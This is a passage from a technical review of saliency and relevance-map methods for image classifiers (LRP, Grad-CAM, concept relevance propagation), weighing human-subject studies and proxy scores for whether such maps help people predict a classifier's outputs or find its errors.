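$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of score} \times \text{reliability of accuracy}}$$

Only about two participants saw each picture with each aid, so the accuracy for a single picture is a rough estimate. If people accepted the correct label 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between pictures, accuracy measured from two viewers per picture would have a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.35 would then show up as 0.22.

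The pictures themselves are another source of error, and they may have the opposite effect by inflating the correlation. A large object in the middle of a picture makes a high localization score easier to get, and people can also recognize it more easily without a map.

The analysis also leaves out the pictures the model mislabelled, where a map would matter most. The boxes mark the true class, so the researchers could use only correctly labelled pictures. On those, accuracy just measures how willing people are to accept the label, so the correlations don't show whether maps with better scores help people catch errors. The correlations also compare pictures within one method, so they don't directly test whether the method with the best average score is the most useful.

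### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin and colleagues compared methods directly, using the usefulness ratio described earlier, in which 1 means the maps made no difference. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures together with the classifier's output, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no maps, because a map can reveal the output without explaining it. The overall usefulness score combines the three rounds.

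The researchers recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed responses from the 723 who passed checks for attention and understanding. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people: six saw maps from different attribution methods, one saw no map, and one saw a control map. The control map marked parts of the picture that tend to catch the eye and did not depend on the classifier. The researchers used it to test whether any coloured overlay would help, for instance by making people look more carefully.

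There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier relied on the background. It was wrong on half the pictures, so people who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.
- *Leaves.* The classifier separated two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart.
- *Foxes.* A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Again, half of its outputs were wrong.

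An asterisk marks a usefulness score significantly above that of the group without maps:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

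In the husky task, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly by the last round, compared with 62.9% for participants without maps. None of the maps helped participants in the fox task.

The gradient was one of the two least useful methods for the huskies and one of the two most useful for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features each classifier used. The husky classifier used the background, a large area that the gradient breaks up into scattered specks. The leaf classifier seemed to use veins and edges, which the gradient can show but Grad-CAM and occlusion blur. Across the six methods, the usefulness scores for these two tasks correlate at only 0.18. A proxy score that ranked the methods in the same order for both tasks would therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

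### Deletion scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's deletion score with its usefulness on each task. The relation was weak and possibly negative, since the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity predicted usefulness no better. μFidelity takes random sets of pixels and checks whether their total attribution matches the fall in the class score when those pixels are removed. The researchers conclude that too much focus on faithfulness seems to come "at the expense of usefulness".

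Six methods per task are too few to support that conclusion. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.6 about three times in four. The leaf task adds little, because five of its six scores lie between 1.10 and 1.13 and each has a standard error of at least 0.02. Correlations over six points can also be misleadingly strong. The usefulness scores for huskies correlate with those for foxes at −0.83, although the fox groups did not differ significantly from each other. The result is good evidence against a strong positive relation between deletion and usefulness, but it does not establish a negative one.

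*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes the same analysis and reaches the same conclusion, so it does not count as an independent replication.

The deletion ranking also depends on the network and the pictures. In 2025, Elisha and colleagues ran a deletion test on a ResNet-50 with photographs of everyday scenes. Grad-CAM scored 14.87 and integrated gradients 18.22, where lower is better. In that test, deletion favoured Grad-CAM, which had also been more useful on the husky task. Tomsett and colleagues showed that removal scores can also rank methods inconsistently from one picture to the next, which would weaken any correlation with people's performance. A low correlation may therefore mean that deletion measures faithfulness poorly, rather than that faithful maps are useless.

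A stronger test would be affordable. It would need about 29 methods to detect a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so testing all 29 on one task would cost roughly $1,500. LRP alone could supply that many kinds of map through its different rules and settings.

### Complexity and similarity

Deletion scores did not explain why every method failed on the foxes, so Colin and colleagues considered other reasons, including that the maps were too complicated to read. They estimated each map's complexity from its file size after JPEG compression. On the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful. But the leaf result was inconclusive, and the fox maps were not complex enough to explain the failure.

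Another possibility was that the highlighted evidence looked too similar in the two classes. If a map marks the ears of both red foxes and kit foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. To measure this similarity, the researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and compared them between classes using LPIPS. This score approximates people's judgements of visual similarity by feeding the patches to a neural network and comparing the activations they produce.

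| Task | Similarity of marked patches, lowest to highest method | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.24 to 0.31 | −0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.28 to 0.44 | −0.62 |
| Foxes | 0.38 to 0.41 | −0.31 |

The correlations in the last column are calculated from the published scores for the six methods on each task. Across all eighteen scores the correlation is −0.76, a much closer relation than Colin and colleagues found for deletion. They suggest that maps may no longer help at all above a certain similarity. However, in their own results, integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on the leaves, as high as any method on the foxes, and was still significantly useful, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

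The near-perfect correlation for the huskies may also have another cause. The classifier relied on snow and grass, which look very different, so a map that correctly marks the background will pick out less similar patches than one that marks the animals' fur. Low similarity on this task could therefore be a sign of a faithful map. If so, the result suggests that faithfulness did matter to participants and that deletion did not measure it.

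### What this means for LRP

Neither study tested a method under the name LRP. The closest method in either was gradient times input, which scored 1.06, 1.05 and 0.95 in Colin and colleagues' three tasks and was never significantly better than no map. As shown earlier, it equals LRP-0 in networks of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Colin and colleagues state that it is equivalent to the epsilon rule when the reference is zero and there are no biases. However, their formula multiplies the picture by the absolute value of the gradient. In the two-pixel network, this would give (8, 1) instead of LRP-0's (8, −1). If their software followed the formula, participants did not see LRP-0 maps.

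Even a true LRP-0 map would reveal little about the rule combinations that practitioners use, which give smoother maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues did test LRP with the alpha-beta rule and found a small benefit, but a study of one attribution method cannot show whether a proxy score can be used to identify the more useful method. The evidence does undermine the assumption that a leading deletion score, such as the epsilon rule achieved in the survey quoted earlier, is a reason to expect people to learn more from the map.

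Participants also had very little practice. In Colin and colleagues' study, they saw fifteen example pictures, and the average time per group ranged from about two and a half to four and a half minutes. The researchers who found the tag in the horse pictures knew the method and the data well, and could edit the pictures to test their suspicions. People with that much experience might find different maps useful, and a proxy score might predict their performance better or worse.

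### Scores that model the viewer

Ray and colleagues report a much stronger relation between a proxy score and people's performance. Because people tend to expect a correct answer when a map marks the relevant part of the picture, their proxy measures how closely each map matches the places where people looked, and compares the average match when the model is right with the average when it is wrong:

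$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\text{average match when right} - \text{average match when wrong}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A map that always marks the relevant object scores near zero, even if it looks plausible. The correlation between this score and participants' accuracy at judging the model was above 0.9.

Averaging explains part of the difference between this result and the correlation of 0.22 for Grad-CAM. Ray and colleagues computed their correlation over groups of questions, and averaging over groups removes most of the noise. If Nguyen and colleagues had sorted their 150 pictures by localization score and averaged them in five groups of 30, a correlation of 0.22 would typically have become about 0.75. The helpfulness score still has an advantage over localization scores because it accounts for whether the model was right.

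The benefits were also modest despite the high correlation. The 30% improvement mentioned earlier was about three percentage points of accuracy, from 57.18% without maps to 60.13% with the best combination of attention and error maps. With another combination, accuracy rose from 49.31% to 60.42% when the model was wrong but fell from 64.02% to 59.53% when it was right, so participants had partly just become more suspicious of the model.

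Ray and colleagues also show that the score is easy to game. A blob in the centre of every picture scored 2.35, while the model's ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. They also used a second network to predict whether the model would be right, and drew a central blob when it predicted a right answer and random noise when it predicted a wrong one. This scored 14.51, nearly twice the score of any of their real explanations. Such a map would help people judge the model without showing them how it reached its answer.

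### Replacing people with a trained model

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model to stand in for human participants. To test whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output, for example, they train the stand-in to predict that output from many inputs and their explanations. Its accuracy on new examples indicates how much relevant information the explanations contain. When two types of explanation produced a significant gap in the stand-in's accuracy, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap among people. They tested four general explanation methods, including SHAP, but not pixel maps. They recommend using the stand-in to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

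Relevance maps would pose a particular problem for this approach because, in the prediction task, the stand-in is given the explanation of the input it has to predict. If the LRP rule conserves relevance exactly, the pixel values add up to the class score, so a stand-in could recover the score by adding them. It would do very well without learning which pixels the classifier relied on, using a method unavailable to people, who can't add up thousands of colours by eye. Rescaling the map or hiding it during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, would prevent this.

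*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) takes a related approach to translation, judging attributions by whether they help train another model. This test can show that an attribution contains usable information, but not that a person would extract it.

### Scores fitted to ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a proxy to predict how people rate explanations. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 pictures. The annotators rated, among other things, whether an explanation agreed with how they would explain the class, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. For a relevance map, the proxy's input is the class label and the picture with the map laid over it.

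This proxy doesn't use the classifier's weights or its outputs on altered pictures, so an edge detector that produced the same overlay as LRP would get the same score. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using the proxy together with a faithfulness score, which would help to tell the two apart. But neither score measures whether the map helps people do anything better.

High ratings from people are not a reliable sign that an explanation helps them predict a model's output. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The study tested this link directly, but it used text and tables, so the result may not carry over exactly to pictures.

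A proxy can predict ratings well for the wrong reason. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined networks trained to predict how authentic people would find a picture. Several reached about 80% of the highest accuracy possible given how much raters disagree, but the VGG networks did so mainly by tracking image quality. A proxy trained on ratings of relevance maps could similarly learn to favour smooth, tidy maps, even where the classifier relies on fine details such as the veins of a leaf.

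## Why might a faithful map still leave a person uninformed?

Even with a faithful relevance map, a viewer may fail to predict the classifier's next output or to notice a mistake. One possible reason is that the map shows where the evidence is but not which features the network detected there. A map also covers only one picture and may not show what the viewer wants to know. Viewers may also fill the gaps with their own explanations. These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies: naming features, showing more maps, comparing classes or training the viewers.

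### Where, but not what

A faithful map can show which part of an image mattered to a model without showing what about that part mattered. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "Northern Flicker". The map marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but the viewer can't tell whether the stripe's colour mattered, its shape, or both. In another of their examples, a network sorts faces into age groups, and the maps for three faces all mark the eyes. By their analysis, the network had responded to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles in the person over 60.

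The detail disappears because a pixel's relevance is a total over everything the network computed from that pixel. Suppose a red, round patch adds 10 to a class score. The map gives the patch a relevance of 10 whichever property was responsible, but the possible networks differ on a patch that is red and square:

| What the network responds to | Relevance of the red, round patch | Contribution of a red, square patch |
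|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10 | 10 |
| Shape only | 10 | 0 |
| Both equally | 10 | 5 |

The map is faithful to all three networks, and a viewer who has only the map cannot choose between them.

The evidence that this gap hurts people is indirect. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the marked patches looked similar in the two classes. We would expect this if viewers could see the right region but not the difference that mattered.

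Knowing where the relevance lies is sometimes enough. The corner of the horse pictures contained little besides the source tag, so relevance there revealed that the network was relying on the tag. Location helps most when the network relies on a region that should not matter at all, and least with bird species or tumours, where good and bad evidence can lie in the same place. Even for the horses, the map did not show whether any other lettering would have had the same effect.

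### One picture at a time

To predict an output for a new picture, a person needs a rule, and a map describes only one case. The two-pixel network shows how a faithful map can lead a viewer to a wrong rule. For the picture (2, 1), its LRP-0 map is (8, −1), and near that picture the score is exactly $4x_1 - x_2$. A viewer might conclude that the second pixel always counts against the class. Applying the same formula to the picture (1, 2) gives a score of 4 − 2 = 2, but $h_1$ is switched off there, so the actual score is 5. The map for this picture, which is also faithful, is (1, 4), so the second pixel is now the main evidence for the class.

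This could explain why the participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study gained so little from twelve LRP maps per question. The explanation fits less well with the husky experiment, where Colin and colleagues' participants learned from a handful of maps and predicted new outputs much better. The difference may be that "it looks at the background" is a short rule that held for nearly every picture, while no short rule describes when a network will miss a cat. If so, single maps help most with classifiers whose behaviour can be described in a sentence.

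Looking at many maps, perhaps sorted by SpRAy, does not solve this problem if a group of maps shows only a location, because a rule drawn from that group will also leave out the property that mattered there.

### Why this class and not that one?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why" question, because the answer needs to give only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

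An ordinary map of a class score has no foil. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 10 for "husky" and 9 for "malamute", a similar breed, and faithful maps divide the scores as follows:

| Region | Husky | Malamute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Coat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Class score* | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The "husky" map marks the head as the main evidence. That is correct, but the head played no part in the choice between the two breeds. Only the coat did. The softmax turns scores into probabilities $p$ in such a way that the choice depends on the difference alone:

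$$\log \frac{p_{\text{husky}}}{p_{\text{malamute}}} = f_{\text{husky}} - f_{\text{malamute}}$$

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient times input. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a user can get the map of this difference by subtracting one LRP-0 map from the other.

The taxonomy by Elisha and colleagues from November 2025 sorts the questions that a map might answer by whether they name a rival and by how broad the classes are:

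| | About a single class | Involving a group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| With a rival | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why husky and not another dog? |

They point out that the usual removal tests check only answers to questions without a rival, and they propose four new scores for the rest. One of these tests a map that marks the evidence for a rival class *B* over the predicted class *A*, such as "convertible" over "sports car". It blacks out the top-ranked pixels in steps, from 10% of the picture to 90%, and takes the area under the curve of the remaining lead:

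$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture with a share α of its pixels blacked out. If the map marks the pixels that make the car look like a convertible, covering them should widen the lead of "sports car". The score can show that a map is a faithful answer to the question with a rival. But the test only removes pixels and has no participants, so it cannot show that people ask that question or learn from the answer.

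Miller's evidence also comes from people explaining events and behaviour to each other, so applying it to coloured maps is a reasonable guess that needs testing. A missing foil cannot explain every disappointing result either. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants only had to say whether a network would report a cat. The foil was "no cat", which a map of the "cat" score already covers, yet the maps barely helped.

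### Reading the map as a justification

When relevance falls on the object, viewers tend to assume that the network had a good reason for its answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave a counterexample in 2019, using a photograph of a husky for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the first map will find it convincing, even though the same marks would fit an absurd answer equally well. Rudin's remedy is to stop explaining opaque models after the fact and, for high-stakes decisions, to build models that people can follow directly.

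Faithful maps for different classes can look alike, as the "husky" and "malamute" maps do in the example above. The method can also cause the similarity, since z-plus produces nearly the same map for every class. Achtibat and colleagues report that maps for a bird classifier almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. A viewer who accepts such a map as the reason for "Northern Flicker" is supplying most of that reason from their own knowledge of birds.

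This may come so easily because, as Miller also found, people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and their biases influence the selection. A map of a 224-by-224-pixel picture contains about 50,000 numbers, so the viewer has to select from them and will probably choose something familiar. Kim and colleagues' participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which fits this account.

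Warning viewers may not solve this problem. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of their participants about shortcuts, but SmoothGrad maps still did not help them reject faulty models. Showing the map for a rival class next to the first one seems more promising, because it gives viewers something that conflicts with their explanation.

### Splitting relevance by internal feature

Achtibat and colleagues responded to the "where, but not what" problem by extending LRP. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), sends relevance through one internal feature at a time. In a convolutional network, the feature is usually a channel. The procedure has four steps:

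1. Run LRP from the class score down to a chosen hidden layer.
2. Add up the relevance in each channel and rank the channels by their totals.
3. Keep the relevance of one channel, set that of all the others to zero, and continue down to the pixels. The result is a map for that channel alone.
4. Search a collection of pictures for those in which the channel received the most relevance, and display the parts that mattered. A person looks at these examples and gives the channel a name, such as "red spot".

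The third step changes the basic LRP rule only by a switch:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid c) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to channel *c* and 0 otherwise. Below the chosen layer, the ordinary rule applies again. If we treat the two hidden neurons of the two-pixel network as channels, the picture (2, 1) gives:

| Relevance that passes through | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
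|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *Both (ordinary LRP-0 map)* | 8 | −1 | 7 |

The ordinary map makes the second pixel look unimportant, but the separate maps show that it had two larger effects that nearly cancelled. The separate maps also help with the picture (1, 2), where $h_1$ is off and only the second pixel's support through $h_2$ remains. But CRP still depends on the propagation rule. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, for example, the first row becomes (4, −1).

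In the fourth step, Achtibat and colleagues choose pictures by how relevant the channel is to the class score, rather than by how strongly they activate the channel, which was the older practice. They do this because a channel can respond strongly to a picture without affecting the class score. In one network, the most activating pictures suggested that a group of channels detected white strokes, but the most relevant pictures showed that the network mainly used these channels to detect written characters.

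For the Northern Flicker, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the body. A viewer of the ordinary map would probably have focused on the head and missed it. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) can also help explain how a model distinguishes between competing classes. Several channels in a VGG-16 respond to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost the opposite.

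### What people did with the features

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on lay participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2022. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of both networks for pictures with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of five groups, with 25 people per group, saw one type of explanation: CRP with example pictures, LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or integrated gradients. Guessing would give 50% in both columns:

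| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM came second and integrated gradients last, so ordinary LRP maps fell between them. CRP's lead over every other method was statistically significant. The published margins of error match those for 175 independent answers per cell, or seven from each participant. If the analysis treated one person's answers as independent, the results are less certain than reported, but CRP's lead of about 17 points over Grad-CAM is large.

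Yet participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods and gave the highest clarity ratings to integrated gradients and LRP. The integrated gradients group was also the most confident, at about 77%, but performed at chance. This is direct evidence that people can confidently interpret a map that contains almost no information about the question they are trying to answer.

The study supports the idea that people need to know what the network found, but it does not isolate the effect of that knowledge. CRP participants saw example pictures as well as maps, and a control group with randomly chosen examples would show how much the relevance contributed. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a factor to study in future work. False alarms are also a problem, because if one classifier in ten used the border, only about a quarter of the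 CRP group's alarms would be correct.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), one of two later studies that tried to make features easier to read, used the language model GPT-4o to name them. GPT-4o looked at the example pictures for each channel, described the common pattern, related it to the picture being explained and wrote a summary. The researchers then asked 21 volunteers about eight ImageNet pictures with five features each. The volunteers agreed in 78% of cases that the description matched the pattern in the examples, but in only 61% that it identified the highlighted areas of the original picture. The second figure was 85% for the most relevant feature and between 52% and 58% for the other four.

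The 61% measures how well a description fits a map, not whether the map is right. A low rating could mean that GPT-4o chose a bad name, that the channel has no simple meaning, or that the volunteer could not see the connection. The volunteers did not predict an output or look for an error, and they did not see ordinary maps for comparison. The volunteers found 65% of the individual explanations useful, but the border experiment showed that such ratings are a poor guide to performance.

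In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 participants pictures with one feature highlighted and asked which of five candidate features of the same class it matched, with examples illustrating each candidate. Participants chose correctly 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% and 34.32% with two older ways of finding features, ACE and MCD. They could pick up to three candidates or none, so the rate for guessing is not simply one in five. Like the experiment in which Bilgiç and colleagues' participants inferred the word behind a map, the task tests whether people can read an explanation, not whether they can predict what the classifier will do. It also had no group with ordinary maps.

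### Is the name right?

Naming a feature means claiming both that a channel mattered to the output and that the name describes what the channel detects. LRP provides the evidence for the first claim, with the strengths and weaknesses of its rules. The second is an interpretation, and a wrong name can be much more persuasive than a wrong patch of colour. Achtibat and colleagues say that their names for the bird features rest on their subjective understanding of the examples. They also show channels that are hard to name, such as several relevant to a koala that all point to the face without any obvious meaning.

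LLEXICORP shows how a plausible story can explain what a map leaves unexplained. For a picture of a cheeseburger, one relevant channel's example images showed matchsticks and other wooden sticks, and its map marked the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that the fries share the sticks' shape and support the answer because people often serve them with cheeseburgers. This may be true, but Kůr and colleagues instruct the language model to look for such connections, including objects that often occur together when the feature itself is missing from the picture, though they allow it to report that a feature is unrelated to the prediction. GPT-4o's knowledge of meals is not evidence about how the classifier works, but covering the fries and running the classifier again would provide some.

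ConEx has a different weakness in how it selects features. GPT-4o proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation program then searches the pictures for them, and ConEx keeps those that occur in at least 15% of the class's pictures and pass a 20% threshold for coverage of the object. It multiplies a map of each feature's presence by the LRP relevance, leaving only places that have both. Snow does not cover a wolf, so the filter would reject it. If the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow put a relevance of 9 on the snow and 1 on the muzzle, the multiplication would remove the snow's 9 and keep the muzzle's 1. ConEx also weights each feature by how much blacking it out lowers the predicted probability. That weight would be tiny for the muzzle, which could alert a careful user, but rescaling the finished map for display would make the muzzle bright again.

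Elisha and colleagues suggest that features which match human ideas may reduce the influence of misleading backgrounds on explanations. If a classifier relies on such backgrounds, its explanations would then hide that defect. The faithfulness results do not rule this out. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their method, ConEx, had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (8.49 against 12.74, where lower is better), but a method restricted to objects can score well on average when most classifiers mainly use objects. A fair test would include networks known to rely on features other than objects.

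Automatic scores for features have the same problem as those for maps. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only some of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and picture collection, and compared the usual quality scores with a more direct test. In this test, a language model describes a feature using captions of picture patches that activate it, then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

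The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. None of the usual scores predicted it well, and they mostly disagreed with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues also ran the test on 16 people, whose results correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 pictures and two features, the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The principle is still useful for CRP, where a good name for a channel should let someone predict when the channel will respond, rather than merely sound right for the picture at hand.

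### Instruments for trained analysts

Defenders of relevance maps can also reply, without relying on named features, that a map may need a trained reader. Nobody expects a lay person to diagnose a patient from an electrocardiogram after a few minutes of practice. This reply is close to the 2015 promise, which was about experts. It also explains why crowd workers do badly with the maps while researchers have used them to find real defects.

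In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a map for a picture of a safe marked a horizontal band with a watermark. CRP identified the channels involved, and the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant ones in turn. The network's confidence fell, but it could still recognise the safe. The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant and found similar watermarks, some of them hard to see, in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The channel also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would have done damage.

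Besides reading a map, the analysts in this investigation formed a hypothesis, intervened in the network and searched the data for further cases. However, as with the horse and aeroplane discoveries, the method's developers reported the success themselves and gave no count of misses or false leads. The five researchers whom Nguyen and colleagues tested did no better with Grad-CAM than lay people did, but we can infer little from a quick labelling task about what a week's investigation could achieve.

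A controlled trial could settle much of this. Researchers would plant shortcuts in some classifiers, leave others sound, and give them to trained analysts who do not know which is which. Half of the analysts would have maps. All would have the same time, data and other tools, including lists of the classifier's errors and the means to edit pictures. Researchers would count the shortcuts found and the sound classifiers wrongly flagged. If maps raised the share of analysts who find a shortcut from 30% to 60%, a trial with about 42 analysts in each group, each examining one classifier, would detect the difference four times out of five. To support the claim about training, the advantage should also grow with practice.

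Success in such a trial would justify using maps to audit a model before its release, but not showing them to a doctor or a customer with each decision. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help lay users, so those uses would need trials with doctors and customers.
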